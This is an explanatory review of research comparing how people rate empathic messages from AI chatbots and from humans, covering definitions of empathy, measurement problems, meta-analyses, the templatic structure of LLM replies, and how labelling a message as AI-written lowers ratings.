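# How people respond to empathy from AI and from humans, and how machine empathy could be fitted to context

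## What empathy means and how studies measure it

Machine empathy is the supportive language that a computer program produces when someone tells it about a problem or good news. Most of it now comes from large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Nearly a quarter of American adults and 13% of adolescents have gone to AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to surveys cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

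Suppose two people are each rejected for a third job in a month and receive the same message: "Three rejections in a month would wear anyone down. You worked hard for this, and of course it hurts." An experimenter tells one that a friend wrote it and the other that a chatbot did. If they react differently, the wording can't be the reason, but their temperaments might be. If hundreds of readers are randomly assigned to be told one or the other, a difference between the groups is probably due to what they believe about the writer.

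Rubin, Li and colleagues made comparisons of this kind in nine studies with 6,282 participants, reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. People found a message more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought it came from a human, according to the Hebrew University's 2025 summary of the work. But Desmond Ong and colleagues concluded in their 2026 review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, that people also tend to rate AI-written language as more empathic than human-written language. These findings leave open how much of an empathic message's value comes from its words and how much comes from having a person behind them.

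### Three components and a disputed word

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into three parts, which Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, call cognitive, emotional and motivational. In plainer words:

- **Understanding** (cognitive empathy) is recognising correctly what another person thinks or feels. A friend realises that the job-seeker is more ashamed than angry.
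- **Shared feeling** (affective or emotional empathy) is feeling something of what the other person feels. The friend's own heart sinks at the news.
- **Concern** (motivational empathy or compassion) is caring about the other person's welfare and wanting to help. The friend wants her to be all right and offers to come round.

These often occur together, but they don't have to. A con man may read his victim's mood accurately without caring about him, and a good nurse can care a great deal about a frightened patient without feeling afraid herself.

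Not everyone uses "empathy" for all three, and some people use it for much more. "Empathy is not hard to define; it's too easy," the psychologist Mark Davis told the Association for Psychological Science, because everybody has a different definition. In a 2026 paper with Konrath, Breithaupt and others, Davis describes two mistakes that result. The "jingle fallacy" is to assume that two processes are the same because they share a name, as when researchers use "empathy" both for catching someone's mood and for wishing them well. The "jangle fallacy" is to treat one process as several because it has several names. Davis and his coauthors would keep "empathy" as an umbrella term but make research claims about "perspective taking", "vicarious affect" and "sympathy/compassion". These match understanding, shared feeling and concern fairly well. The match is loosest for perspective taking, which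 means building a model of someone else's mind, because that model can be wrong, whereas understanding, as defined above, has to be correct.

Confusion about what empathy means also affects how studies measure it. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Judith Hall and Rachel Schwartz say they reviewed more than 400 research articles on empathy from 2001 to 2017. Some authors defined empathy by a single element, some by five or six, and some not at all. Almost half the time, the definition did not fully match what the authors measured. Lay people agree no more than researchers do on what empathy means, according to another SPSP article, and this matters here because lay people supply most of the ratings.

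Research on machine empathy has the same problem. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) scored each reply for compassion by averaging three ratings: how well it reflected the emotional state of the person who had written in, how compassionate it was, and how impersonal it was (reverse-scored). The first rating is about understanding, so a reply could score higher on compassion by describing the person's feelings accurately.

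This may not do much harm if raters form one overall impression and give every question roughly the same answer, and there is evidence that they do. In the first study of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) found that answers to six statements about a reply were so closely correlated that the researchers could average them into one score. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found a similar overlap even among experts, who scored replies on nine qualities, including whether the reply would make someone feel understood, accepted or cared for. Eight of the nine overlapped so heavily that the team doubted the value of keeping them separate.

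But ratings of the components sometimes differ. In their first experiment, Festor and colleagues found that relationship advice from an LLM scored higher than human advice on understanding and on concern, with no reliable difference on shared feeling. A single composite score would have hidden this pattern. However, they measured shared feeling by asking whether the author seemed to experience "similar emotions or situations" to the person seeking advice, so a writer who mentioned a past breakup could score well without feeling anything at the time of writing.

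### Having empathy, expressing it and seeming to have it

Even when the components of empathy are defined, it remains unclear where in an exchange empathy occurs. *The empathy cycle* (Barrett-Lennard, 1981) divides an empathic exchange into phases. One person resonates inwardly with what another expresses, then tries to convey that understanding, and the other person takes it in or doesn't. Barrett-Lennard saw room for "considerable slippage" between the phases and expected measures taken at different phases to be moderately associated at most. A friend may feel deeply for the job-seeker but send a clumsy text, or send a good one that the job-seeker is too upset to take in.

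Barrett-Lennard devised his scheme for humans, but it fits LLMs well because it allows empathy to be expressed and received even when the one expressing it doesn't feel it. Wenger and colleagues see AI this way, because it has no emotional experience with which to share in anyone's suffering and no genuine motivation to relieve it. Almost all participants interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) also regarded AI empathy as a simulation, and one said that AI is "trained and programmed to just display (empathy)".

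Kumar and colleagues study what they call empathic communication, meaning words that acknowledge and respond sensitively to what someone feels. They deliberately set aside whether the speaker has empathy as a trait. Matthew Groh, one of the team, told Northwestern University (2026) that communicating empathy "is a skill", with patterns that both people and LLMs can learn.

Most of the evidence on machines concerns perceived empathy, meaning how empathic a reader or recipient judges a message to be, regardless of what the sender feels. A high score is therefore evidence about the text and its readers, not evidence that a machine feels anything, and a sceptic can accept it and still consider AI empathy fake. On the opposing view, which Wenger and colleagues call recipient-focused, whether the recipient feels cared for and comforted may matter more than what the sender feels. Rating scales cannot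 settle this disagreement because it is about what should matter.

### What researchers ask people

The most common measure is a rating of the message itself. Wenger and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "The response was empathetic". They also asked how the reader felt, with statements such as "Reading this response makes me feel comforted". From their second study onward, they kept the two sets of answers separate. This distinction is useful because a reader can think a condolence letter is beautifully written and get no comfort from it.

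They called the second set "feeling heard", a term that also means different things in different studies. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) defines it as perceiving that one is understood, validated and valued. Wenger and colleagues built their score from feeling comforted, cared for and validated. *Feeling heard* (Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg, 2023) sets more conditions. The person must have been able to say what she wanted (voice), the listener must have shown attention, empathy and respect, and the two must share some common ground, a sense that "we understand each other". The paper's eight-item scale covers all of these. On its account, common ground builds up through back-and-forth, so it has little chance to form in most experiments, which supply only a single written reply. A result about feeling heard in one of these senses may not hold in the others.

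Felt support is a related measure. In *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier version of the work by Rubin and colleagues, participants reported how supported they felt after reading a reply and what positive and negative emotions they had. Instruments such as *SENSE-7* (2025) are designed for longer exchanges.

Some studies ask people to choose between replies, while others ask them to choose between sources. Ovsyannikova and colleagues showed participants two replies to the same story and asked which was better. Wenger and colleagues had participants choose between decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI" before they saw any reply. The two kinds of choice can give opposite results. Ovsyannikova's participants preferred the AI's replies, while Wenger's more often picked the human deck, even though they rated the AI's replies higher when they read them.

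All of these measures are taken at a single moment. To learn whether machine support has lasting benefits, researchers have to ask about something like loneliness days or weeks later. They have seldom done so. Ong and colleagues note that many existing studies are short, according to the APS Observer's *Teaching* column.

### Recipients and outside raters

It also matters who answers the questions. Recipients rate a reply about their own trouble, while outside raters read about a stranger's trouble and judge how empathic the reply seems. Outside raters are more common, according to the APS Observer column, which covers the 23 studies that Ong and colleagues reviewed.

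Many people can judge the same text, whereas a reply to somebody's private trouble has only one recipient. Having several judges lets researchers tell whether a high rating reflects a good reply or a generous rater. Festor and colleagues, for example, planned for 15 separate judgments of each piece of advice under each label.

Outside readers may misjudge what the person felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people reported in their own posts with the emotions readers saw there. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A reader who mistakes shame for anger may give high marks to a reply that soothes anger. Outside readers also disagree with one another about the replies. The experts Kumar and colleagues recruited typically agreed with one another at about 0.58 on a similar scale, and crowdworkers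 agreed less.

One study of people in live conversation reverses the usual result. Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy*, analysed 155 text conversations and found that people rated chatbots as less empathic than human partners, although they rated the conversations with chatbots as better overall. Several features of the study may have lowered the chatbots' empathy ratings, so it doesn't establish that chatbots impress onlookers but disappoint the people who talk to them. Liu and colleagues asked whether the partner "had genuine empathy", which is a question about possessing empathy rather than expressing it. The chatbot's lines began with "Bot:", so users could see that they were talking to a chatbot, and the conversations were about a news article rather than anyone's own trouble. The label probably isn't the whole explanation, because an LLM that rated the same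 conversations without being told which partners were chatbots also scored the chatbots lower. The chatbots had been instructed to write no more than two sentences at a time, which may have left little room for warmth.

Many experiments fall between the two designs. In three of their four studies, Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine themselves in a written scene, such as arriving to visit a father who has just died in his sleep. In the fourth, participants described situations from their own lives and later received replies written for them. Imagining a bereavement is closer to a recipient's experience than judging a stranger's post, but it still differs from being bereaved.

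### Reading the numbers

Some studies use five-point scales and others use seven-point ones, so researchers compare results using a standardised difference, usually Cohen's d or the similar Hedges' g. This is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, advice from the LLM averaged 4.02 out of 5 for overall quality and human advice averaged 3.58, a gap of 0.44. The standard deviations, which measure spread, were 0.95 and 1.20, and combine to about 1.08.

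d = (4.02 − 3.58) / 1.08 ≈ 0.41

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this effect is a little short of medium. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 66% of those for the LLM's advice would be above the average for human advice, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Much of the human advice would still be rated higher than much of the LLM's. The measure also depends on how much raters disagree. If the spread were 0.6, the same gap of 0.44 would give a d of 0.73, even with no improvement in the advice.

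The 0.41 is an example of an authorship effect, the difference in ratings due to who actually wrote the message when the stated source stays the same. A label effect is the difference due to who is named as the writer when the words stay the same, as with the two job-seekers and their one message. In everyday use the two effects occur together, because a chatbot's reply normally appears under the chatbot's name. To separate them, experimenters have to mislabel some messages, presenting machine-written ones as human-written and vice versa.

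## Why people rate machine-written support highly when they do not know its source

When experimenters hide the source of a supportive message, readers usually find the machine's version more empathic. Ong and colleagues pooled the results of separate studies in *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, a short statistical companion to their review. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, give the pooled estimate as a Hedges' g of 0.54, a medium-sized effect, from 19 effect sizes that all favoured AI. At that size, a randomly chosen human reply would outscore a randomly chosen AI reply roughly one time in three.

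### How the gap varies

The gap looks larger in healthcare. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared the empathy of chatbots' and professionals' replies to real patients' questions and complaints. Chatbots scored significantly higher in 13 of them. Pooling a slightly different set of 13 studies gave a standardised difference of 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20) in the chatbots' favour. The researchers calculated that a ChatGPT reply has a 73% chance of seeming more empathic than a professional's.

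That average covers very different results. The individual estimates range from −0.99, a large advantage for doctors, to 2.08, an even larger advantage for ChatGPT over hospital staff who answer complaints. Chance accounts for very little of this spread. One of the largest gaps, 1.91, comes from a 2023 study of doctors who answered strangers' questions on Reddit. Evaluators judged 45.1% of the chatbot's replies empathetic and only 4.6% of the doctors', according to Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. The smallest advantage for AI, 0.15, comes from the only study that used a validated empathy questionnaire. Most of the others asked a single question that the researchers had written themselves. The study with the questionnaire also used just four patient emails and an older model, so its smaller gap can't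 confidently be attributed to the questionnaire.

The pooled difference of 0.87 has other limitations. The raters judged only written text, so they could not hear a doctor's tone of voice or see a doctor's body language, and none of them was the patient who had asked the question. All the pooled studies used ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. Richter and colleagues report a larger pooled difference of 1.02, but it rests on four studies, and their review draws on some of the same research, so it adds little independent support.

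The size of the gap also depends on which humans the machine is compared with. Unpaid doctors answering strangers on Reddit may not be trying very hard to comfort them. Ovsyannikova and colleagues gave the humans a better chance in four experiments with 556 participants. They wrote first-person accounts of five good and five bad experiences and asked ten people recruited online to write a compassionate reply to each. Seven judges then ranked the writers, and the team kept only the best five. GPT-4 wrote five replies to each account, and the team used all of them.

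In the first experiment, 54 participants read one human reply and one AI reply to each account without knowing which was which. The AI's replies averaged 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the humans' 3.50. The reported d of 0.73 is based on how much the gap varied between participants, so it isn't strictly comparable with the pooled figures. The AI's lead was bigger for bad experiences (0.85 points) than for good ones (0.32). Ovsyannikova and colleagues suggest that people may care more about who celebrates with them than about who consoles them. They also point out that people associate empathy with suffering, so a question about compassion may suit bad news better.

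In the third experiment, five trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line replaced the earlier human writers. Participants who didn't know the source still rated the AI's replies 0.83 points higher and picked them as better 74% of the time. The AI kept a smaller lead when the replies carried accurate labels. In a supplementary comparison, the crisis responders did no better than the selected amateurs.

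This is strong evidence that GPT-4 could write a more compassionate-sounding message than people with relevant training, but weaker evidence about crisis work. These volunteers train to help people over the telephone, where they can ask questions, wait, and change course when a caller goes quiet. Here they wrote a single reply, with no further exchange.

Professionals can also rate machine-written support more highly. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed mental health clinicians compared AI advice with experts' answers from a newspaper column, without knowing the source of either. They rated the AI higher on emotional empathy (3.45 against 3.05 out of 5) and motivational empathy (3.66 against 3.27). It also scored higher on cognitive empathy, but that difference could be due to chance. These results only partly match those of Festor and colleagues, whose LLM did not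 reliably score higher on shared feeling. The evidence for an overall AI advantage is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which components of empathy account for it.

### What the replies contain

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, reused 65 questions from the Reddit study. They asked 1,454 members of the public to each read one question and one answer while imagining themselves as the patient. The chatbot's answers again scored higher for empathy (3.25 against 2.60, d = 0.56), whichever source the researchers named.

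Eleven research assistants, who did not know a chatbot was involved, also scored the answers for 13 features on a scale from 1 to 3. The biggest difference was in how rushed the answers seemed, with the doctors averaging 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11. The chatbot's answers also contained more validation of the patient's feelings, more reassurance and far more signs of attention to what the patient had written. Both used the same amount of medical jargon. Among both the doctors' and the chatbot's answers, the warmer and more attentive ones tended to get higher empathy ratings.

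Longer replies do seem to score higher, but length can't fully explain why chatbots are rated above people. Howcroft and colleagues cite two studies in which shorter chatbot replies scored lower. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, however, people wrote 234 words on average and scored 3.71 out of 5 for empathy, while two of the three models wrote 147 and 166 words and scored 4.14 and 4.20.

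That study goes further than the others into the wording itself. The team hired 27 people with psychology degrees to answer posts from Reddit as if they were the writer's close friend, and had three LLMs answer the same 101 posts. Human annotators then went through all 593 replies phrase by phrase and marked what each phrase was doing. They ended up with ten "tactics". Seven of them appear in this invented reply to a woman who is exhausted from looking after her mother:

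| Words of the reply | Tactic | What the tactic does |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry you're dealing with this." | Emotional expression (X) | Gives the writer's own reaction |
| "You drive to your mother's every evening, and your brother never offers to help." | Paraphrasing (P) | Restates what the person said |
| "Anyone would resent that." | Validation (V) | Treats the feeling as normal or justified |
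| "You've shown so much strength already." | Empowerment (E) | Praises the person's character or abilities |
| "You could ask him to take two fixed evenings a week." | Advice (A) | Suggests something to do |
| "Some charities offer respite care, which gives family carers a few hours off." | Information (I) | Supplies facts or resources |
| "Needing a rest doesn't mean you're letting her down." | Reappraisal (R) | Offers another way to see the situation |

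A friend might instead write, "Mine was just the same when Dad was ill, and I didn't speak to him for a year. Does he know how tired you are? I'm free on Thursday if you want a night off." Those three sentences use the other three tactics, which are self-disclosure, questioning and assistance (an offer to do something personally).

Because the annotators recorded the order of the tactics, Gueorguieva and colleagues could treat each reply as a string of letters and search for patterns. The invented reply is XPVEAIR. The opening pattern they found is:

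X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

A question mark means the item is optional. Square brackets mean any of the letters inside, and a plus sign means one or more of them in any order. So the reply may begin with sympathy. It then paraphrases and validates, may add encouragement or more sympathy, and moves on to advice and information mixed with more paraphrasing. The first six letters of the invented reply fit this pattern exactly. The full template continues with reassurance and reappraisal, alternating with more advice.

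The team built the template from these replies, so a good fit was to be expected. They then tried it on a fresh set, made up of 2,962 replies from newer versions of the same models and 1,000 popular Reddit comments, with an LLM marking the tactics. The figures are the percentages of replies that fit:

| | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Opening pattern, first study | 88–92% | 61% |
| Full template, first study | 83–90% | 40% |
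| Opening pattern, second study | 62–88% | 12% |
| Full template, second study | 60–83% | 6% |

When a model's reply fitted the full template, the template accounted for 81–92% of its tactics on average.

Much of the drop from 40% to 6% among humans may come from Reddit users' habit of answering a story with their own. The template has no place for self-disclosure, so the friend's reply above fails to match it from the first sentence. On Reddit, 68% of the comments included some self-disclosure, compared with 17% of the hired writers' replies.

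In the first study, the models never disclosed anything about themselves, which is understandable because a chatbot would have to invent personal experiences to share. They also seldom asked questions. Between about 1% and 11% of their replies contained one, depending on the model. This is harder to explain, since a chatbot can ask a question without making anything up. The set-up may be partly responsible, because the instructions asked for one complete reply of 100 to 150 words and nobody was going to answer.

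The sameness is also easy to miss because it shows only when someone compares many machine replies, which most raters never do. In the first study, people and models both used around five different tactics per reply, so a single machine reply is about as varied as a human one.

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that models score well because they have learned a template that people like. This fits the evidence, but their study describes the replies and doesn't test whether the template causes the high ratings. There is also some doubt because two in five of the hired writers' replies fitted the template, yet the humans still scored lower overall. Perhaps those replies scored as well as the models' and the rest lowered the average, or perhaps the models were better at something the template doesn't capture, such as picking the right detail to paraphrase. Raters could help settle this by comparing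 human replies that fit the template with those that don't.

### The average of a crowd

Where would a model have learned such a template? Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, offers an answer in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026). He compares a model's reply to the "wisdom of the crowd". The classic example is from 1906, when the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses of an animal's weight at a livestock fair. Individual guesses varied widely, but their average came remarkably close, because guesses that were too high cancelled out guesses that were too low. An LLM learns from the writing of an enormous number of people, and Thornton thinks something similar happens to their ways of consoling one another. The process "wears off the sharp edges of individual human responses", he told the Association for Psychological Science. What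 people receive, in his view, is "a synthesis of human empathy". (He also compares AI empathy to a placebo, but that argument is about whether people should use it.)

Averaging explains a good deal of the high ratings. A reply close to the average of what people write should beat most individual replies without superhuman insight, which is roughly what raters found. It should also be bland. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that a few human writers called the other person "babe" or promised to pray for her. Such touches might please some readers and annoy others, so a model that has learned what people typically write would tend to leave them out.

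However, the analogy is loose. The guesses at the fair fell on both sides of the animal's true weight, but there is no single correct reply to a grieving person for people's attempts to fall around. If most people make the same mistake, such as giving advice too soon, averaging will preserve it. Good replies also can't always be blended, because one friend may be right to make the person laugh and another to sit with them in silence.

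The models' use of tactics closely matched that of the psychology graduates hired for the first study, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, though some of the graduates may have secretly used AI, which would inflate the match. If the models simply reproduced the average Reddit comment, they would talk about themselves constantly. Something besides averaging therefore seems to have moved them away from ordinary forum talk and towards the manner of a trained helper. The instruction to act as a "peer supporter" may have contributed, and so may the later stage of training in which developers reward replies that people rate highly.

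The crowd account also explains little about the human side of the comparison. Some of the machine's lead over doctors may come from the doctors being rushed. "It's always available, it's never tired, it's always patient," Ong told the Association for Psychological Science. A rested doctor with twenty minutes to spare might write a much better reply, which would shrink the machine's lead.

### Where the advantage fails

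The two exceptions that Howcroft and colleagues found both come from dermatology, though the specialty probably does little to explain them. In *Comparing the Quality of ChatGPT- and Physician-Generated Responses to Patients' Dermatologic Questions* (2024), the doctors were answering their own patients through a hospital's messaging system. Physician raters found the doctors' replies more empathic than ChatGPT-3.5's. Lay raters also favored the doctors' replies, but the difference could have been due to chance.

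The other exception, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI in health*, is hardly comparable, because a count of phrases isn't a rating of how empathic anyone seemed, and nobody had instructed the model to be empathic. Patients chatted live with either a clinician or the medical model Med-PaLM 2, and researchers counted phrases of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in the transcripts. The clinicians used more of these phrases overall, but the model used more expressions of compassion.

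A newer study gives better evidence that people can rate machine-written text as less empathetic than a human's. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues (2025) gave 129 emergency eye patients in Croatia two sets of discharge instructions for their own visit. The doctor who had treated them wrote one and GPT-5 wrote the other, and the patients didn't know which was which. They rated the doctor's text higher for empathy, 4.30 against 3.97 out of 5. When asked which text they preferred overall, 47 chose the doctor's, 43 chose GPT-5's and 39 had no preference. The result is valuable because the raters were real patients judging instructions meant for them. However, GPT-5 was instructed to write warmly while following a fixed list of headings (diagnosis, therapy, warning signs, follow-up), adding no facts beyond a short clinical summary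 and leaving out any closing remark, which left no room for its usual template.

In both the hospital messaging study and the Croatian one, the human writer was treating the patient. That may matter, because a doctor who remembers that someone is terrified of needles can write something that a model working from a summary would not produce. But in one other study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, professionals also wrote to their own patients with access to their records, and GPT-4 was still rated higher, by 0.48.

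Personal stories seem at first to be another exception. Shen (2024), in *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, had 985 people write about an experience of their own and then read two stories on a similar theme, one by a person and one by GPT-3.5. Readers rated how much empathy they felt for the narrator, rather than the usual measure of how much empathy they received from the writer. When GPT-3.5 had written its stories in advance and readers were not told the source, they felt more empathy for the narrators of the human stories, 4.01 against 3.83 out of 5.

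But the result reversed when GPT-3.5 wrote a new story in response to the reader's own. Those stories scored 4.30, compared with 3.96 for the human ones. The comparison was uneven, because the human stories still came from a stock and none had been written for that particular reader. Even so, it suggests that much of the machine's appeal comes from responding to the individual, which fits the heavy use of paraphrasing in supportive replies. It also shows that self-disclosure works on readers even when the experiences are invented, as all of the model's were.

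### The twentieth reply

Readers may like a template the first time and tire of it later. Someone who confides in the same chatbot every night will read "It's understandable that you feel" about her job, her mother and her knee pain, and may start to feel that nobody is paying attention. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect readers to notice the cadence after several interactions, but they didn't test this.

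The main rating experiments can't show whether people still rate AI replies highly after reading many of them, because no participant read enough. Participants in the study by Ruben and colleagues read one reply, and those in the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues read between four and eight, some of them written by humans. Ovsyannikova and colleagues showed each participant ten AI replies in their first three experiments, but they averaged the ratings, so the published results don't show whether the tenth reply was rated as highly as the first. Someone could check this if their public data files record the order in which the replies were shown.

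People may also get used to the template and come to expect it. Gueorguieva and colleagues worry that users might want the same pattern from their friends and find their clumsier, more personal replies inadequate. On the other hand, a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might learn that a user hates advice and stop giving it, though the experiments tested models without such memory. The template may not be permanent. The share of replies from Qwen models that fitted it fell from 90% to 60% between the two studies, and people now use newer models than those tested.

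## What changes when people are told a machine wrote the message

Readers who rate machine-written support above human support usually don't know which is which, whereas people who turn to a chatbot for support know a machine is replying. Ong and colleagues call the machine's lead the "AI advantage" and the drop when people are told a machine wrote the message the "AI penalty", according to the Association for Psychological Science. In everyday use, a chatbot's reply seems better than a person's only if the advantage is larger than the penalty.

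### Separating the writer from the label

Researchers usually use a two-by-two design to separate the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who readers are told wrote it. They collect messages written by people and by a machine, then label each kind as human-written for some readers and AI-written for others. This produces four sets of ratings, two of them for mislabeled messages.

Festor and colleagues did this with advice to a friend whose relationship might be about to end. They took 50 texts by people and 50 by GPT-4 from an earlier project, choosing those that readers had judged most likely to be human. In the first experiment, each participant read five of the 100 texts at random. Some participants learned that people had written the advice, some that AI had generated it, and some learned nothing about the source. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how satisfied they would be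 to receive it. The averages for the two labelled groups were:

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written advice | 3.64 | 3.52 | 0.12 |
| AI-written advice | 4.13 | 3.91 | 0.22 |
| Authorship effect | 0.49 | 0.39 | |

Within each row, the words stay the same and only the label changes. Human-written advice scored 0.12 points lower with the AI label and AI-written advice scored 0.22 lower, an average label effect of 0.17. The columns compare the two writers under the same label. AI-written advice scored 0.49 points higher than human-written advice under the human label and 0.39 higher under the AI label, an average authorship effect of 0.44.

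The design also shows whether the label matters more for one kind of text than for the other, which statisticians call an interaction. Here the AI label lowered scores by 0.22 points for the machine's advice and 0.12 points for the humans'. That 0.10-point difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance (p = .36), and in the second experiment the difference was in the opposite direction.

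The two averages also give the comparison that matters in everyday use, where the labels are true:

honest gap = authorship effect − label effect = 0.44 − 0.17 = 0.27

This is the gap between AI-written advice labelled AI (3.91) and human-written advice labelled human (3.64). The equation holds for any two-by-two table of averages, with or without an interaction, because it only rearranges the four numbers. So people can rate a message lower when told a machine wrote it and still rate it above the human alternative.

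Participants who were not told the source rated the human advice 3.60 and the AI advice 4.08, nearly the same as those who saw the human label. They probably assumed a person had written the advice, especially since the researchers had picked texts that sounded human. If so, the label effect comes mostly from the AI label lowering ratings.

### A label that many people missed

Festor and colleagues consider the evidence for a bias against AI-labelled text limited, and they present their results as a challenge to earlier studies. In their first experiment, the label's effect on overall quality had a p-value of .038, which missed their cutoff of .01. But missing a strict cutoff isn't evidence that the effect is zero, and ratings were lower under the AI label for both kinds of text.

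A bigger problem with the labels is that 288 of the 931 participants (31%) could not correctly recall their instructions at the end, including what they had learned about the source. The researchers removed these people, so their ratings did not dilute the result directly. Still, if almost a third forgot the label, it probably made little impression on many of those who remembered it. The removals were also uneven, leaving 268 people in the AI-label group, 218 in the human-label group and 155 in the group without a label. If the groups started at about the same size, the unlabelled group lost half its members, while the AI-label group lost only about one in seven. Such uneven losses can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates.

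To address this problem, the team ran a second experiment with a stronger label. Every page repeated the source next to a small picture of a person or a robot, and the researchers dropped the unlabelled condition. This time 103 of 616 participants (17%) failed the check. The label's effect on quality ratings grew to about 0.3 points (p = .002, d = 0.26). Ratings of shared feeling also fell, from 3.41 under the human label to 3.08 under the AI label. Ratings of understanding and concern were lower under the AI label as well, but these differences (p = .04 and p = .012) did not meet the study's cutoff for significance.

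This makes it hard to accept the paper's broader conclusion that readers' beliefs about the author did not affect their judgment. The label mattered more once people noticed it. The machine's advice was still rated higher, however. Under honest labels in the second experiment, it scored 3.95 for quality and the human advice scored 3.67, a gap of 0.28, which is almost the same as before.

### When the label cancels the lead

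Participants in those experiments judged advice written for somebody else's relationship. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak tested people with troubles of their own. Participants described aloud a complicated situation they were dealing with, and either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, wrote a reply. The researchers kept the replies similar in length. Participants later read the reply, labelled correctly or incorrectly as written by a person or an AI, and rated how far it made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for.

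The Korean course page *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* ("Experiment and Statistical Analysis Practice") reruns the analysis on the study's public data from 455 recipients. Bing Chat's replies scored 5.74 out of 7 for feeling heard and the human replies 5.17, an authorship effect of 0.57. Replies labelled human scored 5.81 and replies labelled AI 5.13, a label effect of 0.68 (d = 0.49). There was no sign of an interaction between authorship and label (p = .937). With accurate labels, the human replies therefore lead by about 0.11 points, the difference between the two effects. This small gap is consistent with Ovsyannikova and colleagues' description of the accurately labelled replies as equivalent.

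The tie doesn't hold for two other things the recipients rated: how accurately the reply captured what they had said and how connected they felt to whoever had written it. The AI label lowered accuracy ratings by only 0.32 points but connection ratings by 0.93. The machine's wording gave it a similar advantage on both, 0.69 and 0.64. With honest labels, the machine therefore comes out about 0.37 ahead on accuracy and the human about 0.29 ahead on connection, so a study that measured only one of them could have favored either.

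In medicine, people rate a machine's answers as much more empathetic than doctors' answers even when told that a machine wrote them. Ruben and colleagues took doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to medical questions from Reddit and labelled them, truly or falsely, as written by a doctor or a chatbot. ChatGPT's answers scored 3.65 out of 5 for empathy when participants thought a doctor had written them and 3.30 when they thought a chatbot had. The doctors' answers scored 2.58 when labelled as a doctor's and 2.33 when labelled as a chatbot's. Ratings of quality, trust and liking followed the same pattern.

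Here are the four comparisons side by side. A positive honest gap favours the machine:

| | Authorship effect | Label effect | Honest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment: quality (1–5) | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment: quality (1–5) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Ruben and colleagues: empathy (1–5) | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| *AI can help people feel heard*: feeling heard (1–7) | 0.57 | 0.68 | −0.11 |

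The doctors' rushed answers help explain the machine's large lead in the Reddit study. In the study of feeling heard, the label effect stands out. Perhaps people care more about the source when the trouble is their own, or perhaps they find it harder to accept care than good advice from a machine. The studies differ in too many other ways to tell which explanation is right.

The figures from Ruben and colleagues may also be skewed by who remained in the sample. Participants had to name the stated author correctly, pass an attention check and summarise the patient's question, and only 1,454 of 2,484 did all three. That left 978 people in the two groups with the doctor label and 476 in the two with the chatbot label. If all four groups started out equal, the checks removed roughly one in five people from the doctor groups and three in five from the chatbot groups. Many may have missed the chatbot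 label or refused to believe it. Those who remained may be people who found it plausible that a chatbot would write such an answer, and they might not react to it as everyone else would.

In one study, revealing the true sources reversed the machine's lead. *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain with 84 graduate students in clinical psychology. The students read three excerpts from real therapy sessions and three produced by a customised version of ChatGPT. When the sources were hidden, they rated the machine's excerpts higher for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness. The researchers then swapped the labels, and the excerpts labelled as human scored higher. When the researchers revealed the true sources, the real therapists scored higher on all three ratings.

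The ratings under swapped labels are weak evidence on their own, because the machine's excerpts then had both the wording students already preferred and the more popular label. The final result is more informative because, if it is right, the label affected these students' ratings more than authorship did. But the students had just learned that the researchers had misled them, and some may have raised the therapists' scores to make up for having marked them down. They were also training for the job the machine was imitating, and they judged only six excerpts.

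### One machine reply under two names

In nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, a machine wrote every reply, and participants believed that either a machine or another person had written it. The studies therefore directly measure how the label affects people's responses to machine-written text, but they can't show how a real person's reply would have compared.

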